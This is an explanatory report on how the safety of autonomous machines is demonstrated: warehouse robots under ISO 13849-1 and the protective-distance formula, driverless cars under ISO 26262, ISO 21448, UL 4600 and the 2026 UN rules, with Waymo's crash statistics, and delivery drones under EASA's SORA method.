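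Engineers can estimate a safety function's rate of dangerous failures by adding the rates of its parts. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls this the preferred method. Suppose the scanner has 2 dangerous failures per ten million hours, the controller 1 and the brake control 4. The total is 7, within level d. If the maker switches to a cheaper scanner with a rate of 6, the total rises to 11 and the function drops to level c, even though each part still meets d.

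Self-tests can lower the risk by finding a fault before anyone needs the protection. In the standard's Category 2 design, the controls must either test the safety function at least 100 times as often as it is needed, or test it when it is needed and still prevent the harm. If people trigger a robot's scanner 50 times an hour, the first option means 5,000 tests an hour, or more than one a second.

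According to DGUV, the maker also has to describe each safety function in detail, including the event that triggers it, the reaction, the permitted response time, and the conditions for a restart. The 2023 edition also requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function. That seems sensible after the forklift accident, since frequent alarms tempt workers to skip the emergency stop.

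A performance level is little evidence that the maker chose the right function. The forklift's sensors could have met level e without protecting the coordinator, because they didn't cover the space where he was working.

### How far away the robot has to react

A robot can't stop instantly, and a person may be walking towards it as it brakes. The protective distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can start to react and still stop before they touch. A common way to calculate it is:

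S = vh(Tr + Ts) + vr·Tr + Ss + C

- S is the protective distance.
- vh is the person's speed towards the robot.
- Tr is the reaction time, between detecting the person and starting to brake.
- Ts is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- vr is the robot's speed.
- Ss is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is an allowance for the part of the body that gets past the sensor before it reacts, and for measurement errors.

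Engineers developed this formula for robot arms, and it used to be in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), which compares the old and new editions of ISO 10218, reports that the formula is now in a normative annex, a binding part of the standard. If nothing measures the person's speed, designers assume 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021).

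For example, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second might react in 0.1 seconds, covering 0.2 metres, and then brake to a stop in 0.5 seconds over another 0.5 metres. In those 0.6 seconds, a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, S is 1.86 metres.

These times are realistic for an arm. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes one that took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. A robot with a tall load may need to brake more gently so that the load doesn't slide off. In the table, the speed and braking change, while the reaction time and allowance stay the same.

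| Robot's speed | Braking | Time to stop | Distance to stop | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0.5 s | 0.5 m | 1.9 m |
| 1 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0.25 s | 0.13 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 m/s² | 2 s | 2 m | 5.8 m |
| 1 m/s | 1 m/s² | 1 s | 0.5 m | 2.6 m |

If the robot braked gently from full speed, it would have to react to anyone within 5.8 metres. More than half of that distance is how far the person could walk in the two seconds the robot takes to slow down.

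Not every rule accounts for the person's movement. According to TÜV Rheinland, the 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 required a truck to stop before hitting "a stationary person", and people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path were outside that edition's scope. For someone standing still, the first term of the formula is zero, so the robot in the first example needs only 0.9 metres. The scope of the 2023 edition doesn't repeat this exclusion, but a distance calculated for a stationary person can still be too short for someone who is moving.

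In a three-metre aisle, a robot one metre wide passes within a metre of the racks on both sides. If it had to keep 1.9 metres from everyone, it would stop for every worker at a shelf. If it stops only for people in a long, narrow zone ahead, it can pass those workers but has almost no time to react when one steps back into its path. The remedies are a lower speed, a wider aisle or separate routes for robots and workers, all of which change the design of the machine or the site.

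Slowing down early also avoids many full stops. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot arm surrounded by two zones. The arm runs at normal speed while nobody is in the outer zone, slows steadily as a person comes closer, and stops when the person reaches the inner zone. If the inner zone ends at 2 metres and the outer one at 4, the arm moves at half speed when someone is 3 metres away.

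### Why the safety function usually has no learned parts

Even if the pallet robot has a camera and a trained model that can recognise people, makers usually leave the decision to stop to the scanner and a simple program. This is partly because ISO 13849-1 provides no route for approving the model. DGUV notes that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. Under the standard, developers write down what the program must do and then check each stage of the work against that description. This works for a rule such as "stop if anything is within 1.9 metres", but nobody can write a similarly complete specification of what a person looks like to a camera.

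Testing alone is a slow way to show that a detector is safe. If a detector makes no dangerous mistakes in a trial, its makers can be 95% confident that its true rate of such mistakes per hour is below 3 divided by the number of hours tested. To show fewer than one dangerous mistake per million hours, the limit for level d, they would need three million hours without one. That would take a hundred robots running day and night almost three and a half years. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the trial, and the makers might have to start again after retraining the model. Testing on recorded images could be faster, but only if the images include enough rare cases, such as a worker kneeling behind a pallet.

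Leaving the model out makes the robot stop more often than necessary. The scanner can't tell a person from a piece of plastic, or someone walking away from someone approaching, so the robot has to treat everything in its zone as a person about to walk into it. People who hear alarms all day also start to ignore them. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate everywhere the robot and a person could move next. These methods let an arm keep working with someone only about 0.2 metres away, but they depend on continuous measurements of the person's body position.

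The scanner can also be less safe than a good camera system. A scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane near the floor won't detect someone leaning into the robot's path from a ladder, but a camera system with a trained model might.

A maker can get some of the benefit by letting the model make the robot more cautious but never less. The robot slows down if the camera detects a person on a ladder, but the scanner's zone stays the same if the camera detects only boxes. A false alarm delays the robot by a few seconds, and if the model misses someone, the scanner's protection is unchanged. But this doesn't recover the lost productivity, because the robot must still stop for the plastic.

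### Robots that fall over when they lose power

So far we have assumed that a stationary robot is safe. A wheeled robot can cut its drive power, brake and stay where it is, but a two-legged humanoid must constantly adjust its joints to stay balanced. If a safety controller cuts the humanoid's power, it may fall on the person the controller was meant to protect. A 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor can release up to about 0.6 kJ in a fall, half the energy of our loaded pallet robot at full speed. If it is 1.7 metres tall, it can hit someone 1.7 metres from its feet.

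ISO 13849-1 already requires makers to specify what a machine does when it loses energy, and DGUV suggests extra mechanical brakes as one possible measure. A brake can hold a raised fork in place, but locking a humanoid's joints in mid-stride doesn't help much, because a rigid body leaning too far forward still falls.

The humanoid therefore needs power and working balance software to stop safely, at least until it has crouched or sat down. This makes the balance software part of the safety function, where makers usually try to avoid complicated programs. It also makes the protective distance difficult to calculate, because the stopping time varies. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that the stopping time depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride. The researchers fence off the humanoid with a light curtain, a row of beams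 that detects anyone who crosses it, and base the distance on the longest stopping time they measured. For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, each extra half second of stopping time adds 0.8 metres to the distance. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, so the researchers limit its speed and where it can go.

They suggest that engineers can assess the sensors and the safety controller with established methods, but they don't claim a certified level for the complete humanoid. This limit is reasonable because the worst case measured in a series of tests may not be the true worst case, especially if nobody tested the robot on a slippery floor or with a heavy box in its arms.

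Existing standards don't fully cover balancing robots in industrial settings. BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 3691-4 excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, doesn't apply in industrial settings. ISO is writing a standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, so it still had to pass further drafts and votes before publication. It will cover legged robots and self-balancing wheeled robots, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. ISO plans a second part on installing them safely.

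### What EU law adds

Following ISO 3691-4 is voluntary in the EU. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 3691-4* (2024), the Slovak edition of the standard, describes it as "one voluntary means" of meeting the requirements of the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive. A maker can choose another method, but must then show that it meets the same legal requirements.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces that directive. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, gives its application date as 20 January 2027 in *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, although a few provisions already apply. Machines placed on the EU market before that date must comply with the 2006 directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

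The Regulation covers warehouse robots because it defines machinery broadly, as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system other than human or animal effort. It excludes aircraft, and road vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle approval law, but includes machinery mounted on them. It therefore covers a crane mounted on a driverless lorry but not the lorry itself. It also excludes research machinery for temporary use in laboratories and machines specially designed for military or police use.

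Under the Regulation, a company that builds robots only for its own warehouses counts as a manufacturer and has the same basic duties as one that sells them. Software alone can count as a safety component. The Regulation also has rules on recording, on supervising autonomous mobile machines, and on outside assessment of some machine-learning safety components.

A physical or digital change made to a robot after its sale may count as a "substantial modification" under the Regulation if the manufacturer hadn't planned it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety controls, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Suppose a warehouse installs software that raises the pallet robot's top speed from 1 metre per second to 2. With gentle braking, its protective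 distance grows from 2.6 to 5.8 metres. If the scanner's range is too short and the site has to fit a new one and rework the safety controls, the update could qualify. A retrained person detector that only makes the robot slow down earlier probably would not.

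## How is a driverless vehicle shown to be safe?

A driverless car on a busy street can't treat everything around it as a person and stop, as a warehouse robot can with everything in its path. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) the car needs more than 20 metres to stop, and parked cars, lamp posts and drifting plastic bags are often closer than that. It relies on learned components to work out which of these things might move into its way. Its makers have to argue that these components are good enough, whereas makers of warehouse robots usually keep such components out of the safety function.

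### Which standard deals with what

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed brake controller or sensor. For each hazard, engineers rate how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could still prevent that harm. These ratings determine the hazard's automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A to D, with stricter design and testing requirements towards D. Because a driverless car has no driver to intervene, its maker generally has to assume that nobody on board will correct a failure, which pushes many hazards towards level D.

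ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as the functional insufficiency behind Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, like low sun or a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Once they know a scenario is hazardous, they can improve the design or exclude the scenario from the operational design domain. They also have to search for hazardous scenarios nobody has thought of. Deciding when they have searched enough always takes judgement, because nobody can count the scenarios still missing.

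UL 4600 covers the whole safety case for an autonomous product. It lists topics the case has to address, including maintenance, people outside the vehicle and changes after release, but it doesn't prescribe a road test with a pass mark. A manufacturer can use its ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 work as evidence, and use UL 4600 to look for gaps between the two standards.

Uber's driving system reported no failure in the Tempe crash, so a search for faults would have found little. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 were both published after the crash. An engineer following ISO 21448 would ask what happens when someone crosses the street outside a crosswalk, and one following UL 4600 should ask whether the human operator will be watching the road.

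### Yielding to a pedestrian at night

Suppose a maker claims that its car yields to pedestrians at night on lit city streets at speeds up to 30 mph. Nobody can test that claim directly, so the maker splits it into smaller ones.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a pedestrian in dark clothing at 40 metres | Track runs with dummies; recordings from night driving | Glare, rain, unusual postures |
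| The software predicts the person's path even when it is unsure what it has detected | Simulations; replays of recorded crossings | Kinds of crossing that nobody included |
| The car stops within 30 metres on a wet road | Measured stops with a full load and worn tyres | Ice or spilt oil |
| The car still stops in time if a sensor or computer fails | Tests in which engineers disable parts on purpose | One cause that disables several parts |
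| The car recognises when it has left its operational design domain | Tests with street lights switched off | A gradual change, such as thickening fog |

The distances come from the physics of braking. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 22 metres to stop from 30 mph. On a wet road, where it might manage only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 29 metres. Detecting an obstacle at 40 metres therefore leaves a margin of about 11 metres in the wet, or 0.8 seconds at 30 mph.

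Suppose the engineers drive past a dummy 300 times and the car detects it every time. By the same arithmetic as for a warehouse robot's person detector, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. But at a rate of 1 in 100, a fleet that meets 10,000 pedestrians a night would miss 100 of them. Engineers therefore combine track results with recordings and simulation, and use different kinds of sensor so that the lidar may still detect a pedestrian who is hard to pick out on camera. They also need evidence that the sensors don't fail together, because conditions such as heavy rain can affect both.

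### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules that make this kind of argument central to vehicle approval. It adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is mainly for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a proposal from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum.

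The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members do so, the Regulation will enter into force on about 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date for the rules, about a month after the vote. The Global Technical Regulation has no equivalent date for manufacturers, because each country decides whether and how to write it into its own law. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

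Under both UN texts, a manufacturer must show in a safety case that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The national approval authority reviews the case under Regulation No. 185, while the reviewer under the Global Technical Regulation varies by country (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, a recorder (the DSSAD), and a process for monitoring its vehicles in use.

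Carmakers' main complaint is that nobody has defined the competent and careful driver in measurable terms. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, made this point in comments on the January draft of the Global Technical Regulation, although it supported the text overall. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would partly address this by having manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept. It would treat no single approach as better than the others, so one manufacturer might assume that a careful driver slows to 20 mph on a dark street full of parked cars, while another assumes the driver continues at 30.

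The January draft also said that the system's driving "shall not cause" collisions. The Alliance calls this unachievable, because sensors can be obscured, people behave unpredictably and cars take time to stop. It would prefer a ban on unreasonable risk. The objection is only partly convincing. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, no software can prevent the impact, but few people would say the car caused it. It is harder to decide whether the car should have been passing the van more slowly, and a ban on unreasonable risk wouldn't settle that either.

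The rules require evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can run thousands of versions of the same night-time crossing, including ones too dangerous to stage. Track tests use real sensors and brakes but cover far fewer situations. Driving on public roads exposes the car to situations nobody planned, but very few are dangerous enough to test its limits.

Simulation is useful only if it matches reality, so the rules require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. One way is to repeat real track runs in the simulator and compare the results. If the car needs 29 metres to stop on a wet track but only 25 in the simulator, any simulated stop with less than four metres to spare might have been a collision. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, authorities would judge whether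 each test environment suits its purpose, and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

The Alliance finds the credibility rules too prescriptive because they cover even the qualifications of the people who run the simulations. Its more serious complaint is that the draft doesn't specify how much validation is enough. A session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) confirms that the rules rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on tests with pass/fail criteria. The assessment therefore depends heavily on the skill of the people who review the safety case.

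Those reviewers may have to start without finished guidance. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum could adopt it in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 is due to enter into force. The Regulation also needs some corrections. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the UK found requirements with no instructions for assessing them.

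In another paper on the same site, Japan raises a more basic problem with systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task. Such a model may never produce a separate output that identifies a pedestrian, so engineers can't test detection and prediction separately, though the table above assumes they can. They can still test whether the car stops, but if it doesn't, they will find it harder to work out why or to show that a correction works in untested situations. Japan proposes to identify the issues first and then decide whether to amend the rules.

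### Why miles alone are weak evidence

Counting deaths can't easily replace these arguments, because human drivers cause so few deaths per mile. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate of fatal crashes at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014.

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles without a death, the maker can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. For the maker to show at that confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a mid-range figure for human drivers, the fleet has to drive 250 million miles without a death. If one person dies, it has to drive about 395 million miles.

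Even a very safe car could easily fail this test.

| True death rate of the driverless car | Expected deaths in 250 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| One-tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably have at least one death in that distance. One death therefore doesn't show that a system is more dangerous than human drivers, and a clean record over a few million miles gives almost no evidence about its rate of deaths.

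The calculation also assumes that the death rate stays the same, while the software keeps changing. Waymo's fleet had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, according to Waymo's safety page, an increase of about 17 million miles a month. If a company of this size released new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles would only show that the version's death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, which is 15 times the human rate.

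Adding up the miles driven by successive software versions gives a larger total, but the total is only valid evidence if no update made the car more dangerous. In 2024, an update made Amazon's delivery drones more dangerous. It is more reasonable to assume an update did no harm if engineers can show that it affects only a limited function, such as choosing where to drop off passengers. New places cause a similar problem, since miles on city streets are poor evidence about motorways or snow. Waymo uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and later checks that process against the crash record.

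Near misses provide evidence sooner because they happen much more often than deaths. The European Commission has tested measures of crash risk on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, it would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. A driverless car might follow closely at less risk than a person because it reacts faster, so makers would need to check that the measure works for their cars.

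### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Injuries and airbag deployments are common enough that comparing their rates with those of human drivers doesn't require billions of miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed study of this kind. It is Waymo's own research and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The researchers derived the human crash rates from police reports and state mileage data, and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

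Waymo has since applied the same methods to its 271.3 million miles. The table gives the approximate number of crashes for Waymo and for average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as independent random events and don't allow for errors in the figures for human drivers.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
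| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% (84–97%) |

The figure for serious injuries may make Waymo's vehicles look slightly safer than they are. Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report before publishing. Recent crashes could therefore be missing from the count.

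An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, reached a similar conclusion by counting crashes serious enough to report to the police. *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, found that Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

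IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, against 222 billion miles by human drivers. Chance alone could put the true reduction in the crash rate anywhere between about 60% and 76%, but it can't plausibly account for the whole reduction, even with only 64 crashes. Waymo's reply to objections about sample size is that the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the smaller group, and that a large difference shows up even in a small sample.

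The results for individual cities are less reliable. IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The Austin figure comes from only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. A human driver at the overall rate would have had about two crashes in that distance, so one crash more or less changes the result substantially.

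Which human drivers the cars are compared with matters more than the sample size. Both comparisons include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers travel. That is reasonable for that purpose, but the standard in the UN rules is a competent and careful driver, and beating the average driver doesn't prove that a car meets it.

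Human-driven cars are also older on average, and many lack modern aids such as automatic braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo helps separate the effect of the car from that of the driver. It compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those for human drivers in the latest generation of vehicles. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. Compared with all human drivers, it had 88% and 92% fewer. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, although Waymo took part in this study too.

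Some adjustments to the human data are debatable. Many people don't report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for an estimated 32% that go unreported. This is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that it may not fit every city. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Neither comparison includes motorways, and Waymo says its cities get no appreciable snow.

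Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, supports that complaint with figures. Jang used a language model to classify crash descriptions that companies had filed with NHTSA. The work is a single-author preprint, so its results need checking, but it identifies some specific traps:

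- About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. This accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes with driverless and human-driven cars hurt someone.
- Companies tow their cars for reasons other than damage, such as a sensor knocked out of alignment. In 791 crashes a tow truck took away only the driverless company's car, and in 159 it took the other party's.
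- Companies write the descriptions themselves and can leave things out. In 46% of crashes where a police agency was on record, the model judged that nobody would have called the police, because the description didn't mention them.

Omissions of this kind could also have lowered the IIHS count, because its researchers relied on company descriptions to decide which crashes to include. But even if IIHS had missed half of Waymo's crashes, the true reduction would still be about 37%.

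Jang also compared the kinds of crash, which doesn't require mileage data. A smaller share of driverless cars' crashes involved one vehicle turning across another's path, or involved no other road user. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was rarely the one behind. This fits the IIHS finding that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

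Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers in these cities, but they don't apply to other companies. Waymo was the only operator that published enough mileage for IIHS to calculate a rate, and under Jang's strictest definition of driverless, 455 of the 456 crashes were Waymo's.

### Where US federal policy stands

The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but the vote created no duty for American manufacturers. They still certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and tyres. No federal standard yet sets how safely an automated driving system must drive. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work on performance requirements in March 2026.

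US law requires vehicle safety standards to use objective terms and test procedures. That is hard to reconcile with a safety case, because a reviewer has to judge its argument. Sidley thinks that the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, but that the text may still influence what American regulators accept as good evidence.

NHTSA has more control over vehicles that don't meet existing standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. Their makers need an exemption before selling or commercially deploying them. Since June 2025 NHTSA has been willing to attach operating conditions to an exemption and revise them later, so a maker might start in a small area at low speed and expand as the system improves. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car may need no exemption, and so would avoid these conditions. NHTSA has also proposed changing several standards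 for vehicles without manual controls, including the rules on windscreen wipers and gear displays. If fewer vehicles then need exemptions, NHTSA will have fewer opportunities to impose such conditions.

NHTSA's general advice on automated driving dates from 2017. The agency's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces a voluntary replacement, which NHTSA will issue as draft chapters and later combine into one document. In October 2026 the list of possible chapters included safety cases, testing methods, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The public can comment until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend that date.

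The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. It aims to replace the current state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

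## How is an autonomous drone shown to be safe?

Aviation authorities assess a drone together with its planned flight, including the route, the height and the number of people underneath. They do this because a drone that loses power will probably hit nobody over a ploughed field but could kill someone over a shopping street.

European law puts the simplest flights in an "open" category, which needs no authorisation. The most dangerous flights, such as those carrying passengers, fall in a "certified" category, which is regulated much like ordinary aviation. A parcel delivery beyond the pilot's sight normally falls in the "specific" category in between, where the operator must apply for authorisation with a supporting risk assessment.

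The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by JARUS, a group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes it for use in the EU. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) introduced version 2.5 and left version 2.0 in force. Countries are now phasing out version 2.0. Norway accepted new applications under that version until 31 March 2026, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025). Norwegian authorisations last two years, so some flights approved under version 2.0 may continue into 2028.

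### A delivery over a suburb

SORA aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. This target should make drones no more dangerous to bystanders than crewed aircraft, according to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which contains the full method.

Suppose a supermarket wants to deliver groceries to a suburb with a drone that measures 2.5 metres across, weighs 20 kg with its load and flies at up to 30 metres per second. The supermarket marks out the space the drone will fly in, with a margin in case it strays. It then adds a buffer on the ground, where the drone should come down if the crew loses control. A simple rule is to make the buffer as wide as the drone's maximum flying height, so a drone that flies at up to 100 metres needs a 100-metre buffer on each side.

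The ground risk class depends on the drone's size and speed and on the highest population density in that area. A route over a field therefore counts as suburban if the buffer reaches a housing estate. The table gives the classes for drones up to 3 metres across with a top speed of 35 metres per second or less.

| Area | People per km² | Ground risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Closed to outsiders | – | 1 |
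| Forest or very large farms | under 5 | 3 |
| Small farms | under 50 | 4 |
| Homes on large plots | under 500 | 5 |
| Suburb | under 5,000 | 6 |
| City centre | under 50,000 | 7 |
| Crowd | over 50,000 | 8 |

The acceptable crash rate depends heavily on population density, as a rough calculation shows. EASA assumes that a crashing drone of this size endangers anyone within an area of about 65 square metres, and that most impacts are fatal. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.325 people on average. If everyone were outdoors, about one crash in three would kill someone, and the drone could crash only once in 325,000 flight hours without exceeding the target. Over small farms, with 50 people per square kilometre, it could crash once in 3,250 hours. SORA's classes are coarser than this, but each step also represents about a tenfold change in risk.

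The supermarket can lower its class from 6 by reducing the danger to people below. It can subtract one point because most residents will be indoors and a drone under 25 kg is unlikely to break through a roof. It can subtract another for a parachute if the designer has evidence that the parachute cuts the risk by about 90%. The suburb is then in class 4, the same as small farms without these measures.

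The point given for people being indoors relies on an average. EASA cites research that people spend at most 10% of their time outside, but accepts that more people will be exposed at certain times and places. For example, half of a suburb's residents might be in their gardens on a warm Saturday afternoon.

The parachute can change where the drone comes down, so the supermarket has to recalculate the buffer, which may now reach a busier street. The parachute must also stay fully effective after any single failure that causes a loss of control. In Amazon's 2024 crashes, for example, a parachute that relied on the same faulty height reading as the motors might have stayed closed.

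A further point is available if the crew, or the drone itself, watches the ground and steers around people. When the drone does this itself, the safety argument relies partly on a learned person detector, which makers of warehouse robots usually avoid. EASA wants the detection to be reliable but lets national authorities decide what evidence is good enough.

### Other aircraft

SORA sorts airspace into four classes, from a to d, according to how often a drone is likely to meet a crewed aircraft. The class depends on the flight's height, its distance from airports, whether air traffic control manages the airspace, and whether the land below is urban or rural.

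Suppose the supermarket's route starts in class c. The company might lower it to class b by not flying when a nearby flying club is active. The company must then show that the drone can avoid any aircraft that still appears. In class b, EASA expects low-flying drones to do this mostly by dropping quickly to a height where crewed aircraft never fly. Busier classes require better detection and may require more complex manoeuvres.

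### How much evidence the flight needs

The ground and air classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must provide stronger evidence that the drone will stay under control. The table shows how the level varies between flights.

| Flight | Ground class | Air class | SAIL | Evidence for the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
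| Suburb, no measures | 6 | c | V | Type certificate from EASA |
| Suburb, people indoors, parachute | 4 | c | IV | Design verification report from EASA |
| The same, in quieter airspace | 4 | b | III | Designer's own statement |
| Small farms, parachute | 3 | b | II | Designer's own statement |

A type certificate is the full design approval that airliners need, so the supermarket has a strong incentive to stay at level III. The parachute alone would not keep it there, because in class c airspace the level never falls below IV, however few people are on the ground.

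The level also sets how thoroughly the supermarket must meet 17 safety objectives, on subjects such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link and bad weather. At low robustness, the supermarket can usually declare that it meets an objective. At medium, it normally has to supply evidence as well, and at high, the authority or a body it appoints checks the claim. Robustness depends on the quality of the safety measure as well as the proof for it, and the lower of the two ratings counts. For example, an excellent parachute supported only by its maker's declaration rates as low and earns no points.

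| SAIL | Not required | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| IV | 0 | 0 | 13 | 4 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

At level III, only the objective for the operator's procedures needs high robustness, and the only objective the supermarket can skip is designing essential components to an airworthiness standard. This focus on procedures suits a simple drone that a careful crew controls, but it's a weakness for one that flies itself. Better crew procedures would not have corrected the software fault in Amazon's drones during the flight. A European designer at level III would still have to declare that its drone was reliable, but EASA would not necessarily verify the claim.

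None of the 17 objectives deals specifically with learned components. EASA does give extra guidance on system safety for designs with novel or complex features and little operating experience, when operators want to use them at level II. SORA also doesn't cover cybersecurity or, for now, collisions between two drones, although companies with many drones are expected to keep their own drones from colliding with each other.

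The supermarket also has to plan for the drone flying away. The drone could travel 5.4 kilometres in three minutes at top speed, so the supermarket has to check the average population density within that distance. At level III, basic containment, such as a function that ends the flight when the drone leaves its permitted area, is enough for an ordinary suburb. If a stadium within a kilometre holds 50,000 people on a match day, the supermarket needs stronger containment or has to stop flying that day.

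The operator then collects its claims and evidence in a "comprehensive safety portfolio", SORA's term for a safety case. The national authority reviews the portfolio before deciding whether to authorise the flights.

A company that flies enough drones may lose control of one fairly often, even if every drone meets these requirements. At level IV, EASA expects the design to keep losses of control below one per 10,000 flight hours. If each of Amazon's nearly 6,000 daily flights took ten minutes, the fleet would fly 1,000 hours a day, and at that rate it could lose control of a drone every ten days. Most of those losses should harm nobody, but at SORA's target of one death per million hours, the fleet could kill someone about every three years.

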